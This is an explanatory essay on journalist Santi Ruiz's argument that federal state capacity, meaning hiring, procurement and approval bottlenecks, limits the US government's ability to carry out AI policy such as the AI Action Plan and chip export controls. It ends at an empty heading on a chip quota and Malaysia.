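# Santi Ruiz on state capacity as a precondition for governing advanced AI

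## Santi Ruiz, Statecraft and what he means by state capacity

Santi Ruiz is a journalist and editor who writes and hosts Statecraft, an interview newsletter and podcast about how the United States government makes and carries out policy. His recurring subject is state capacity, a government's ability to achieve its own policy goals. Applied to artificial intelligence, his view implies that a national AI strategy or a limit on chip exports will do little unless federal agencies can hire people who understand the technology, buy the systems they need and act in time. Ruiz does not appear to have made this argument in any single essay, so readers have to piece it together from remarks in a March 2025 essay, his introductions and editor's notes, and his questions to officials.

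### Ruiz and the interview series

Ruiz covered science and technology for the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, and ran Interact, a community of technologists, according to his biography at the Institute for Progress (IFP). He then became senior editor at IFP, a Washington innovation policy think tank that supported *Statecraft* from its launch in August 2023. He has since left IFP, and in *Statecraft* episode notes from autumn 2026 he named Leah Sargeant as his successor as editorial director and described himself as Journalist-in-Residence at Johns Hopkins University's School of Government and Policy.

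Statecraft began with a practical aim. In its first-anniversary edition, in 2024, Ruiz explained that officials know a great deal that nobody has written down, such as whom to write to inside an agency, what to say, and what the law permits. He looked for people who were leaving the federal government, so many of the conversations were like exit interviews. He said elected officials and people hoping to return to government made poor guests because they were protecting their political capital. The first interview was about PEPFAR, the American program against HIV/AIDS abroad.

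Statecraft has since widened its range, with episodes from the first half of 2026 covering medical research grants, city halls, nonprofits, the student aid form and presidential power. Some of the guests were serving officials. Ruiz also publishes his own essays there. In January he wrote that the series had reached 109 episodes and nearly 30,000 subscribers, with a growing readership in Congress and the executive branch (Statecraft, 2026).

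Interviews like these are useful for learning how a procedure works from the inside. They are weaker evidence about causes, because the guests are often people with a success to explain, and cases where the same method failed may never be covered.

### What the term covers

State capacity started as an academic term. *State Capacity* (Koyama, 2026) traces the modern concept to Michael Mann and Charles Tilly in the 1980s, and its entry into mainstream economics to Tim Besley and Torsten Persson in the late 2000s. *Introducing Statecraft* (Ruiz and Leffew, 2023), the launch announcement, used the term for the government's ability to do what it sets out to do. Ruiz and Leffew saw a shared sense on left and right that this ability had withered, and cited the slow federal response to COVID-19, visa backlogs, the failed launch of the Obamacare website and California's unbuilt high-speed rail.

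*State Capacity and American Power* (Lewis, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, defines state capacity as the ability of governments to do what their citizens ask of them, which makes democratic responsiveness part of the concept. Ruiz's definition leaves open where the goal comes from and whether it is a good one. By his definition, an agency that quickly enforces a badly designed AI rule has plenty of capacity, so capacity can be at most one condition of governing AI well.

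### Why Ruiz blames rules

At the launch, Ruiz and Leffew declined to say whether the remedy was more funding or fewer regulations, writing that agencies differ too much for any single change to build capacity. Two years later, in an October roundup for Statecraft (2025), Ruiz took a firmer view. He wrote that most frustrations with government come from rules that constrain the people working in it, so making federal bureaucrats behave less like bureaucrats means removing the rules that require the behavior. Reforms that only cut headcount or add constraints might be good or bad on other grounds, he argued, but they would not make government more efficient, since overstaffing did not cause the problem.

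The rules Ruiz has in mind are the procurement and hiring procedures and paperwork law that bind government agencies. Whether government should regulate private companies less is a separate question, though he has also written that he mostly accepts the theory that overregulation holds back economic growth.

He credits the idea to Jennifer Pahlka, who used to run the civic technology group Code for America and wrote the book *Recoding America*. She has been Statecraft's most frequent guest, and she explains the mechanism that his short statement leaves out. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Pahlka (2024) illustrates it with FISMA, the federal information security law. FISMA gives software teams a list of some 300 security controls, and a competent team should pick those that fit its system. But a launch needs signatures from several layers of management, and few of the people signing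 can judge which controls matter. Compliance officers have good reason to insist on all 300, since an omitted control will look like negligence if something later goes wrong. So the team works through the whole list, even when everyone involved is diligent and competent. That adds months or even years to the schedule and takes time away from testing, which leaves the software less secure than a selective plan would have.

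Blame makes the habit stronger. In Statecraft's *What Can the Brits Teach Us About State Capacity?* (2024), Pahlka described her work on California's unemployment insurance during the pandemic, when the state had a backlog of 1.3 million claims. It had brought in about 5,000 contractors, mostly through the consulting firm Deloitte, but they could not process claims, partly because state law reserved the work for permanent staff and partly because the job took about 17 years to learn. The department was so afraid of fraud that it flagged applicants for small mismatches such as a missing middle initial. Criminal rings using stolen data submitted perfect matches, so their claims went through easily.

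The case supports Ruiz on one point, since thousands of extra workers could not overcome the procedure. But staffing still mattered. The state was also calling experienced people back from retirement as fast as it could, because only they knew how to work the system.

Ruiz questioned Pahlka's account. He said that voters care a great deal about fraud and that pressure for fair and honest services seems to be a basic feature of democracy, and he asked how officials could escape the defensive habits this pressure produces. Pahlka answered that legislators should learn to remove mandates as often as they add them. She also said lawmakers should use oversight hearings to examine the constraints they have piled on an agency before expressing outrage at the result.

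Ruiz applies the same reasoning to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the second Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, which Elon Musk initially led. Dismissing recent hires makes sense, he wrote, to someone who thinks the government has too many employees, but it does nothing for good employees held back by process.

Adding controls can be worse. In Statecraft's *What Trump Can Learn From Nixon*, a 2026 review of a book by the former Nixon official Richard Nathan, Ruiz collected recent examples from press reports. Kristi Noem, as Secretary of Homeland Security, personally reviewed every contract above $100,000, which left more than 1,000 pending, including search-and-rescue deployments during floods in Texas. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set the same threshold, leaving 200 contracts pending at the federal oceans and weather agency. Staff at the Environmental Protection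 Agency had to send DOGE a one-page justification for any expense over $50,000, and could file it only between 3 and 6 p.m. Ruiz found the precedent in Nathan's account of Nixon's White House, where aides who tried to directly supervise agencies got caught up in routine administration, had less time for strategy, and undercut the Cabinet secretaries whose help they needed.

These examples are good evidence that a new layer of approval slows an agency down. They are weaker evidence about the effects of removing older layers, some of which exist because agencies misused money or hid what they were doing. Ruiz himself has pointed to repeated findings by inspectors general that USAID, the foreign aid agency, could not track where its money went in Afghanistan. He has also reported that PEPFAR failed for months to give Republican congressional staff a list of its subgrantees. His general rule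 offers no test for telling a useless constraint from one that keeps an agency accountable.

### Pay, freedom and the Recoding America Fund

The left and the right do not always mean the same thing by state capacity. Ruiz takes this point from Sam Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation who works on AI policy, and both say the two meanings are compatible. Ruiz says that DOGE uses the right-leaning definition, and he saw it focus on the number of federal employees and the dollars saved. Judging by his examples, the left-leaning definition puts more weight on the civil service itself. He argues that a government that wants to be as effective as Singapore's has to do things that have historically been considered left-wing, "like paying civil servants more and giving them more freedom."

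So his position involves more than deregulating the bureaucracy. Better pay costs money, and more freedom means trusting officials whom many conservatives distrust. A president who believes the civil service is working against him will want closer control, and hearing that it backfires is unlikely to satisfy him unless he has another way to get his policies carried out. Ruiz, following Nathan, answers in the Nixon essay that a president must choose between relying on trusted Cabinet secretaries and running agencies from the White House, because the second undermines the first.

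Ruiz also has a formal role in the reform movement whose ideas he reports on. The October 2025 roundup announced the Recoding America Fund, Pahlka's philanthropic effort to spend $120 million over six years on state capacity, and Ruiz disclosed that he would serve on its board. The fund aims to help government attract and keep the right people, give them the right work, equip them with suitable systems, and let them test and learn as they go. Its chief executive, Anne Healy, was previously deputy to the chief economist of USAID.

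Andrew Greenway, a former British official whom Ruiz interviewed alongside Pahlka, illustrated the last of the four aims with Universal Credit, which merged several British welfare benefits into one. Officials first wrote detailed requirements and handed them to contractors. After three years and roughly half a billion dollars, no member of the public had tried the service. A new team of about 30 people then built a working prototype, tried it on a small number of claimants in one area, corrected it and extended it step by step. When the pandemic increased demand twelvefold in 2020, the system kept working. Greenway added that this way of working is still an exception in Britain, and that it took a declared crisis to bring it about.

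### The link to artificial intelligence

Ruiz's most explicit statement about AI takes up a few lines of *50 Thoughts on DOGE*, a numbered list that Statecraft published in March 2025. He labeled his confidence in the whole essay "low to medium" and admitted that he had wrongly expected DOGE to resemble an advisory commission. He also thought he had listened too much to Vivek Ramaswamy, its early co-leader, who wanted to concentrate on cutting regulation. Instead, he saw DOGE chasing headcount and spending figures and often misreading federal contract data. He condemned the dismantling of USAID as egregious. He listed as positives the recruitment of real technical talent, the modernization of tax data systems and the promise of better technology across the government.

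Ruiz expected major advances in AI during Trump's presidency and called technology modernization in the federal government "essential for navigating that reality." He did not know whether DOGE would deliver much of it, and wrote that the agencies that escaped the deepest cuts might or might not come out stronger. He quoted Dean Ball, later the lead author of the White House's AI Action Plan, as saying that a country with "excess intelligence but dysfunctional institutions" may not remain a superpower for long.

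The passage's forecast about AI has held up well, since models now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Ruiz only asserted the second half, that the government needs modern systems to cope. He did not say which systems, which agencies or what failure he feared. He came closest elsewhere in the essay, when he complained that DOGE had dismissed some of the people best placed to keep powerful AI technology out of China's hands.

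Some readers criticized the essay for excusing DOGE, and others for being too hard on it. Ruiz replied in Statecraft's *Highlights from the Comments on "50 Thoughts on DOGE"* that he was trying to judge it impartially, and that an observer in 1935 would have struggled to judge the New Deal. One commenter was unpersuaded and asked whether concentrating power around one person had ever improved a state's capacity or its ability to make credible commitments. The objection also has some force against the constraint theory, because some of the rules that slow officials down let companies and citizens predict what the government will do.

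Ruiz's writing in 2026 has developed his account of bureaucracy more than his account of AI. The Nixon essay, his fullest recent treatment of constraints, does not mention AI. His January plans for the newsletter give no thesis about it, and the notes to an October episode mention it as a source of new money for philanthropy. The question of whether AI might eliminate the problem of state capacity altogether came up in *How to Build State Capacity*, a 2024 panel with Hammond and Pahlka that Ruiz moderated.

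Pahlka made the connection at greater length in her 2024 essay, arguing that responsible use of AI will depend far more on the government's competence and capacity than on its rules. She was writing only about AI inside government and expressly set aside the regulation of private companies. Ruiz's remark about modernization likewise concerns the government's own equipment. His interviews with officials come closer to the wider question of governing AI. In October 2025, he asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, how a small White House office could carry out the AI Action Plan without the levers that a department such as Energy has.

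## Hiring, technical staff and procurement

Ruiz's most concrete complaint about DOGE, made in his March 2025 Statecraft essay, is that federal personnel rules pushed its cuts onto the more talented and useful employees. He had predicted this on a podcast in December 2024, before the cuts began.

### How the rules select who leaves

An agency conducting a layoff, which the government calls a reduction in force, cannot simply keep its best people. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), explained the ranking to Ruiz in Statecraft's *Merit vs. Tenure*, an interview from mid-2026. The agency sorts its staff into three groups: people with more than three years of service, people with less or in probationary jobs, and temporary workers. Within each group, disabled veterans rank highest, followed by other veterans and then everyone else. Within each of these categories,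 the agency ranks people by years of service, adjusted for recent performance ratings. It cuts from the bottom of the list, so an excellent engineer in her second year will usually lose her job before a mediocre one who has been there almost twenty years.

Senior staff who lose their positions can also displace junior staff by "retreating" to lower-graded jobs that the agency is keeping.

Probationary employees are even easier to dismiss, because an agency can do so without conducting a layoff. Ruiz noted that they cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' cases, unless they allege discrimination or retaliation for whistleblowing. DOGE targeted probationary employees and people hired under special authorities. Ruiz described the probationary employees as often "younger, less entrenched, more technologically savvy," and said they were exactly the people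 he would not have fired.

He offered no data on their ages or skills, and probationary status is a poor guide to experience. In October 2025, Nextgov/FCW's *How Trump's OPM director wants to attract tech talent* described the case of Victor Udoewa, whom the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recruited in 2023 to work on AI and public health data. He had taken his first government job in 2009 and had since worked at NASA and two other agencies. The CDC still dismissed him in the February 2025 purge of probationary workers because he was new to that agency. A federal judge later found that OPM had illegally required the mass firings, but did not order agencies to reinstate the workers.

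But the layoff rules explain only a small part of the losses. In Statecraft's *99.8% of Federal Employees Get Good Performance Reviews. Why?*, from December 2025, Kupor told Ruiz that about 25,000 of the roughly 300,000 people leaving government that year had gone through probationary dismissals or layoffs. The rest had resigned under a paid program, retired early or left in the ordinary way. Ruiz said the figure was new to him, but that the administration had plainly been trying to cut headcount by either route. Rob Shriver, a former acting director of OPM, told Nextgov/FCW that people took the resignation offer because the administration was treating them so badly.

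Kupor conceded that agencies could not always control who took the resignation offer. Staff with good prospects elsewhere, probably including many technologists, had the least reason to stay. The Internal Revenue Service had lost 2,000 technology employees by June 2025, and the Labor Department's technology office lost about 40% of its staff before bringing some back. Nobody seems to have a reliable total for technical staff across the government.

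### The dismissals at the Bureau of Industry and Security

Ruiz's AI example is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on goods such as advanced AI chips. By his account, DOGE dismissed about 15 of its roughly 500 people. In his view, at least a handful of them were among those best positioned to keep the most powerful AI technologies out of Chinese hands.

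That last part is Ruiz's personal judgment. He did not name the employees, describe their jobs or cite anyone else's assessment of them. Since the 15 people made up only 3% of the agency, the strength of the example depends on whether he was right about them.

Later events at BIS are better documented. In late March 2025, the White House budget office withheld $20 million in emergency funding, or 10.5% of the agency's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Six Democratic senators called the decision illegal. For fiscal 2026, though, BIS secured a 23% budget increase, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation reprinted by TTNews.

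Bloomberg's reporters also found that headcount had fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024. Even if none of the 15 employees lost to DOGE came back, they would make up only about a seventh of that drop. The later losses included at least 13 senior officials who left or were forced out of the unit that writes the rules and issues licenses. Nine of them had been at BIS for a decade or more. The director responsible for semiconductor licensing and at least 15 licensing officers were gone. These departures strengthen Ruiz's worry about lost expertise, but rules that protect long service cannot explain them. A person familiar with the agency told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

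Most of the new money for BIS pays for hundreds of enforcement positions, but the agency is also short of experienced people in licensing and rulemaking, so the money will not simply restore what it lost. BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026. At the end of that month, Senator Elizabeth Warren was still asking, in a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), how many employees had left and how many BIS had replaced. The 20% staff loss she cited is for the whole Commerce Department.

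### Hiring as well as firing

In a November 2024 article for The Free Press, Ruiz complained that the system makes it too hard to remove poor bureaucrats and to hire better ones. He recommended three tools for hiring. Agencies could test technically skilled applicants in bulk. They could also borrow more academics for part-time work on special projects under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. And the Office of Personnel Management could push agencies to make more use of direct hire authority, which lets them skip some steps of the normal hiring procedure.

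Four months later, he wrote that DOGE had worked only on firing. The administration was also closing the Presidential Management Fellowship, a small program that brought in new graduates outside the usual process.

The fullest version of the testing idea appears in the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a collection of proposals that Ruiz co-edited. Its chapter on hiring, rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*, is by Sophia Brown-Heidenreich of the Foundation for American Innovation and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technologists in policy jobs. They describe how hiring for an ordinary vacancy goes wrong. Applicants rate their own abilities on a questionnaire, and nobody checks the answers. Human resources staff with no background in the subject then compare résumés with the job description, which rewards people who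 copy its wording. After the agency applies veterans' preference, the hiring manager sees three names and has to start over if none is suitable. Only 51% of postings on the federal jobs site lead to a hire, and critical technical posts often take six to nine months to fill.

Brown-Heidenreich and Zwetsloot want specialists in the field to assess the candidates instead. In pilots at the health and interior departments, the share of qualified applicants among those reaching hiring managers rose from zero to 52%, and hiring time fell by 63%. They also want agencies to share lists of approved candidates, so that several can hire from one round of tests. The results are encouraging, but they come from a few pilots and do not show how the new employees performed. The method also takes specialists away from their regular work, which is a problem for an office that has few of them.

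Some legal obstacles to testing are already gone. In the December 2025 Statecraft interview, Ruiz pointed to a 2024 law that favors skills-based hiring and to the end of a consent decree from the early 1980s. Under that decree, the government had dropped its civil service exam because minority applicants scored lower. Kupor said OPM had made more progress on tests of teamwork and temperament than on technical tests. OPM had asked private companies whether it could buy their tests for jobs such as software development.

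Ruiz gave a favorable example of special hiring powers in the same conversation. The office that ran the CHIPS Act's semiconductor subsidies used direct hire and a related authority to recruit people from Wall Street, and he found it hard to see how they would have entered government otherwise. But the office had to go to the White House to get 25 positions. Faster hiring also would not resolve his complaint about layoffs, because new recruits would still have little seniority to protect them when the next cuts come.

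### Ratings, layoffs and veterans' preference

Ruiz used both interviews with Kupor to ask how far OPM could change these rules without Congress. In one exchange, he said that agencies removed fewer than 6,000 employees for poor performance or misconduct in 2024, about 0.2% of the workforce, and asked what the share would be in a private company. Kupor gave his own estimate that involuntary turnover of 5 to 10% is normal for almost all companies. A low removal rate does not measure how many poor performers there are, because some quit before anyone removes them.

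Kupor said that about 70% of federal employees received a performance rating of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale and only 0.2% fell below a 3. The 99.8% in the episode's title is the share rated 3 or higher, although he also said 98% at one point. OPM now limits the two highest ratings to 30% of senior executives and directs 60% of executive bonus money to that group.

The weak ratings matter because OPM wants to base layoffs on them. Under a rule that was still a proposal at the time of the mid-2026 interview, an employee would earn up to seven points for each of the last three annual ratings, or 21 in total. Veterans would get three extra points, or five if disabled, and length of service would only break ties. Kupor's adviser Noah Peters told Statecraft that the Defense Department had adopted a performance-first system in 2017 and largely kept it.

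This would address Ruiz's complaint about tenure in principle, but when most employees have similar ratings, the veterans' points and the tiebreaker would still decide many cases. Peters admitted that the ratings don't distinguish enough between people, but thought they were better than seniority. The change would not have protected the probationary staff at BIS, whom DOGE removed without a formal layoff.

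Ruiz said he had heard of vacancies where only veterans made the final list even though other applicants were much better qualified. Kupor explained that veterans get 5 or 10 extra points on a 100-point scale, and Peters added that the law puts disabled veterans at the top of the list of eligible candidates. Veterans make up 28% of the federal civilian workforce. Peters thought the preference only partly explained this, since veterans' share is much higher at the defense and veterans departments than at, say, the Environmental Protection Agency.

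Ruiz also defended the existing rules, noting that many people oppose giving managers more freedom because it could let them hand jobs to friends and relatives. Kupor replied that the government had gone much too far in guarding against patronage. That is harder to accept because the May 2025 hiring plan from his agency, OPM, included an essay question asking applicants for their favorite Trump administration policy, as Nextgov/FCW reported.

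### The Tech Force and federal pay

In March 2025, Ruiz acknowledged that DOGE might start hiring after the painful cuts were over, but he would not rely on that without evidence. That December, OPM launched the Tech Force to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two-year terms, with a target of 1,000 for the first group.

Kupor said about 500 engineers had started work by mid-November 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). In May, the program had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started. By June, about 60 had. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding for the slow start. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval program for cloud services, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave afterward. OPM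 says it will still reach its goal.

Hiring 500 engineers in under a year is an improvement on the AI hiring drive that the Biden administration began in 2023, which brought in at least 200 people. But it replaces only a quarter of the number of technology staff that the IRS alone had lost by mid-2025. The program also recruits engineers in general, so we can't tell from the total how many understand advanced AI or work on or near AI policy.

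OPM's wider recruiting effort breaks less with the past than the cuts did. The Biden administration had also used Kupor's methods, including student job sites and postings shared by several agencies (Newhouse, 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*). In August, OPM set a governmentwide goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early-career workers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). Only 7% of federal employees are under 30, compared with 22 to 23% of other workers.

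Pay is harder to fix. Kupor used $159,000 as the salary for GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale, and said he could not raise the ceiling without Congress. OPM can approve higher pay for critical skills, but for no more than 800 people across the government unless the president waives the limit. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers and engineers far more than a GS-15 salary, and often add stock. Kupor said the government was "never going to pay people half a million dollars" and that he was not asking it to.

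He thinks pay is a smaller obstacle than the government's habit of advertising lifetime job security to young people who want interesting problems. Part of the gap may also come from rules that place skilled recruits in too low a grade because they lack years of experience. OPM thinks it can change these rules by itself. This might attract a 24-year-old programmer for a two-year stint, but it seems less likely to attract the experienced AI specialists an agency would need to judge a company's technical claims. Ruiz himself thinks an effective civil service needs better pay.

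### Contractors and government systems

Agencies that cannot hire technical staff often get them through contractors. Ruiz called the largest federal contractors, or "Beltway bandits," malign actors that benefit from wasteful contracting, and he counted their fear of losing access among the good things about DOGE. The essay included no examples to support the charge against the contractors.

Ruiz made a more careful argument in his questions to Kupor. The government spends about $750 billion a year on contractors, has roughly twice as many of them as full-time workers, and pays a premium for their labor. Ruiz asked whether federal headcount should therefore go up, and Kupor said maybe. Kupor accepts contractors for temporary surges and for skills the government cannot recruit at its own pay rates, but thinks they have too often become a shadow workforce. He said the Clinton administration's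 staff cuts had this effect because agencies replaced employees with contractors. OPM now tells agencies to budget for employees and contractors together, so that cutting one does not just increase spending on the other.

Kupor's own agency, OPM, cut its contractors by nearly two-thirds in 2025, but its information technology office still had 50% more contractors than employees in mid-2026. NASA has identified 3,000 contractor roles to bring in-house, reasoning that it cannot leave essential skills to outsiders.

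The same shortage of people hinders the modernization of government systems, which Ruiz supports. He praised DOGE's work on tax data, but within months the IRS had lost those 2,000 technology employees. OPM's watchdog warned that the loss of IT workers, together with a hiring freeze, had put a health insurance program for postal workers at risk of failure. New software needs staff who can run it, so DOGE's cuts worked against the part of its program that Ruiz liked most.

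### The Commerce Department's contract backlog

Even an agency with enough staff and money can stall if nobody there is allowed to sign contracts. Ruiz raised this problem with Dean Ball in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, recorded in 2025 shortly after Ball left the White House. His example was Howard Lutnick's personal review of Commerce Department contracts above $100,000. About 200 contracts were already waiting at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and another 5,700 were due to expire that year. Some of the contracts were for bulk office supplies. If a quarter of the expiring contracts needed Lutnick's approval, he would have to make about six decisions every working day for that agency alone.

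Ruiz described the backlog as a flaw in the administration's management model, which relies on clear chains of command under trusted principals. Ball agreed that it was a failure mode of that style and said companies have the same problem. He added that President Trump was not a micromanager. Ruiz accepted that but said large organizations several levels down were still waiting on individual political appointees.

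Ball also conceded that this model is very likely to produce bottlenecks under Cabinet secretaries who are "total micromanagers" rather than delegators. The habit also spreads, because once a secretary insists on seeing everything of a certain kind, the deputy who used to handle it has a reason to insist on reviewing it too, so that staff don't bypass the deputy. Ball joked that the problem might last until AI agents could make copies of secretaries.

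Lutnick's department also contains BIS, which has more to do with governing AI than the weather agency does. People familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that Lutnick often demanded the final say there too, delaying chip licenses and even staff travel, and that the under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on being able to veto nearly every license. According to TTNews, another person familiar with the agency's operations called the account of Lutnick's involvement false and denied that closer control had caused a backlog. In November 2026, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported that former Commerce officials were still describing "micromanaging" under Lutnick.

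## Carrying out the AI Action Plan and chip export controls

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended more than 90 actions for the Commerce Department and other agencies, on subjects from data center permits to export enforcement. Dean Ball, its organizing author, worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president but has no budget for running programs and cannot order departments to act. In a September 2025 Statecraft interview with Ruiz, Ball said that writing the plan was hard enough, "but the hard part is the implementation."

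### How Ball wrote and cleared the plan

President Trump ordered the plan in his first week back in office and allowed 180 days for it. OSTP took the lead, and for most of that time Ball "held the pen," which meant that he chose between agencies when they wanted incompatible changes.

Ball wanted the AI Action Plan to consist of actions agencies could start immediately with the legal powers and money they already had. He put a paragraph of explanation and a handful of specific actions under each of several dozen objectives. He called the plan a "should" document with no "shalls." Because it was not binding, he had unusual freedom to decide how agencies would approve it.

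Government policy normally goes through an interagency process, in which every department with a stake comments on the draft and agrees to it. Ball thought this process was good and necessary, and OSTP used it for the executive orders that accompanied the plan. But he feared that sending a document as broad as the plan around the whole government would lead to leaks, delays and objections from career staff he knew nothing about.

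Ball divided the plan so that each agency received the actions that named it or touched its work, along with the explanatory paragraph. If one action out of five named an agency, it saw all five. Commerce appears so often that it saw almost the whole plan. Ball estimated that this created 20 or perhaps 40 small interagency processes running at once. White House offices read the full text about a month before publication, while the agencies got it at the last minute and had to approve only their own parts. Before sending anything out, Ball used AI to simulate each agency's likely objections.

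The draft was about three-quarters finished by late April. Ball spent the next two and a half months negotiating wording and winning over agency leaders, often in person. He said none of them was surprised by their tasks in the plan.

The method was fast, but it gave most agencies little chance to notice when the plan's objectives would compete for the same specialists. Relying on existing budgets also meant that understaffed agencies got new tasks without new staff.

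### Unwilling agencies and unable ones

Ruiz told Ball that he had two kinds of questions about implementation: how to get an agency to attempt something it isn't formally required to do, and how to help an agency succeed at something it already wants to do.

Most of Ball's methods address the first. The months of groundwork helped, as did a launch event with the president, the vice president and five Cabinet secretaries. Ruiz agreed that such backing matters and said this was the one lesson he had taken from the whole interview series. The plan's good reception, which Ball had not expected, gave it prestige inside the government. In Ball's last weeks there, more officials were asking for OSTP's opinion, and agencies had begun citing the plan to justify their own related projects.

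If an agency stalls, Ball's advice was to find out what is blocking it, try to settle the matter with the agency directly, and call the White House chief of staff if that fails. He also recommended deadlines because, in his experience, the parts of an executive order that get done are the ones with dates. A presidential appearance works even better because the project has to be ready by then, so he suggested scheduling a visit by the president or the defense secretary to a drone testing ground or a high-security data center.

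These methods depend on the attention of a few busy people. Ball said the chief of staff plans about 10 days ahead, and the president cannot visit 90 projects. A deadline may make an agency work faster, but it doesn't give the staff the expertise to build a secure data center.

Ruiz gave an even harder example, the plan's recommendation that the intelligence agencies monitor what China's leading AI labs can do. He added that their findings would have to reach political leaders undistorted. Even if every agency is willing, someone has to know which technical developments to look for, several organizations have to pool what they collect, and someone has to keep checking that the reports arrive and are good.

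Ball called this one of the hardest items in the plan. He said it needs people who understand AI, but that his own technical knowledge was little help in getting an intelligence agency to act. That takes people who know how the agency works and have already earned its trust. Ball had barely worked with the intelligence agencies, which he said was part of why he had left. OSTP already had some skilled implementers, and he had advised it to look for more.

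Ruiz did not think political backing was enough. A Cabinet secretary cannot personally chase the intelligence agencies for a report every two weeks, he said, so the work requires "a whole stack of people" who are good at carrying out that official's wishes. He added that every agency has internal resistance that support from the top does not remove. This is one of the few places where Ruiz himself applies the capacity argument to an AI policy. He drew on his general knowledge of government and did not cite a case in which AI monitoring had failed for lack of staff.

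### How many people OSTP needs

Ruiz had also pointed out that OSTP was much smaller than under President Biden. Ball thought it had 25 or 30 people when he left, and former staff had told him that the Biden office had about 150. He argued that the smaller office had still done "considerably more." He said that extra people can get in each other's way, and that separate teams for biosecurity and biotechnology would probably spend much of their time fighting over who owned which issues.

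He gave no measure of what either office had achieved, and the two had different responsibilities. Under Biden, the National Security Council led most of the important policy work, including some of the technology policy that OSTP might otherwise have handled. In late May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who also ran the council, reorganized it, and nearly all AI work passed to Ball by default. OSTP therefore did more in 2025 partly because it had more responsibilities. Ball thought the change strengthened the office inside the White House but perhaps weakened it in dealing with Cabinet departments, which find it harder to resist OSTP when the council is also involved.

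A small office is also better suited to drafting a plan than to carrying it out. One person can write a strategy, as Ball more or less did. But if 30 people divided the plan's recommendations among themselves, each would be responsible for at least three, on top of the office's work on quantum computing, drones and research funding. Ball agreed that follow-through would be harder, telling Ruiz that "OSTP is going to have to staff up." He also expected the office to have turf wars to settle.

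In the October 2025 Statecraft interview, Ruiz asked OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, how the office could carry out the plan without a department's powers. Kratsios replied that there might be "a slight misunderstanding." He said that no part of the president's executive office has a real budget for running programs, because the law set it up to advise the president and bring agencies together. The agencies supply the money and legal powers. For instance, the Department of Energy has national laboratories with almost $10 billion in spending, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology sets standards. OSTP gathers the heads of the science agencies in a council and works out who will do what. Kratsios added that the whole Cabinet now wanted to take part in AI policy.

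In a note to the transcript, Ruiz wrote that he was not sure what misunderstanding Kratsios meant. Ruiz's question had already acknowledged that OSTP's power was informal. Kratsios had explained how the arrangement works when agencies are willing and able, but said little about what OSTP does when one falls short.

Kratsios was more forthcoming about staff. Asked about technical talent, he ranked it high among the things he wished the government did better. He said much of the difficulty lies in hiring law. People joining his office must also give up any shares in technology companies, he said, which is a lot to ask of someone who has spent years building a portfolio.

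The Pentagon has struggled to staff its oversight of AI. In 2022 it assigned one office to oversee the military's responsible use of AI. By February 2026 the office had filled three of its 10 authorized positions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Meanwhile the department had adopted a strategy to speed up AI development and reported 378 uses of the technology. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found problems with both staffing and collaboration. Hiring alone would not have solved the collaboration problems. In *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing needs, define roles in its forum for responsible AI, and decide how often the forum should meet.

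### How much of the plan agencies have carried out

On the day the White House released the plan, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) that its value would depend on how agencies put it into operation. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) offers an independent count. The Washington research institution divided the plan into 103 recommendations and looked for public evidence on each up to August 27, 2026:

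| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

Agencies had completed or partly carried out 59% of the plan, with "completed" meaning that an agency had produced a public administrative output, such as guidance or a new program. The Wilson Center found much less evidence of results. Commerce had received 78 applications for its program to promote American AI exports but had not publicly named any priority packages. The Energy Department had chosen four sites for data centers on federal land, but none was finished. It had also identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, before the plan came out, so not all of the later progress can be attributed to the plan.

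OSTP's own tasks show a similar split. It quickly asked the public which federal regulations were holding back AI. It was also supposed to set up a way for companies that make synthetic DNA to warn each other about suspicious customers. The Wilson Center could not find any such arrangement, though it noted that some biosecurity work may not be public.

This roughly fits Ruiz's argument, since progress was strongest where a department could act by issuing a document and weaker where agencies had to cooperate for a long time. The work that progressed less also needed construction, money from Congress and agreements with foreign governments, which a better-staffed OSTP could not supply. The Wilson Center attributed the slow progress on infrastructure to how difficult it has become to build anything in America, and did not fault the administration.

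The count cannot settle Ruiz's intelligence example, because successful monitoring of Chinese labs would probably stay secret. The closest public work is by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. It has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with its British counterpart, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. Testing a released model is much easier than finding out what a lab is still building. The Wilson Center could not tell from public evidence how other agencies use the findings.

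### A chip quota and the Malaysia problem

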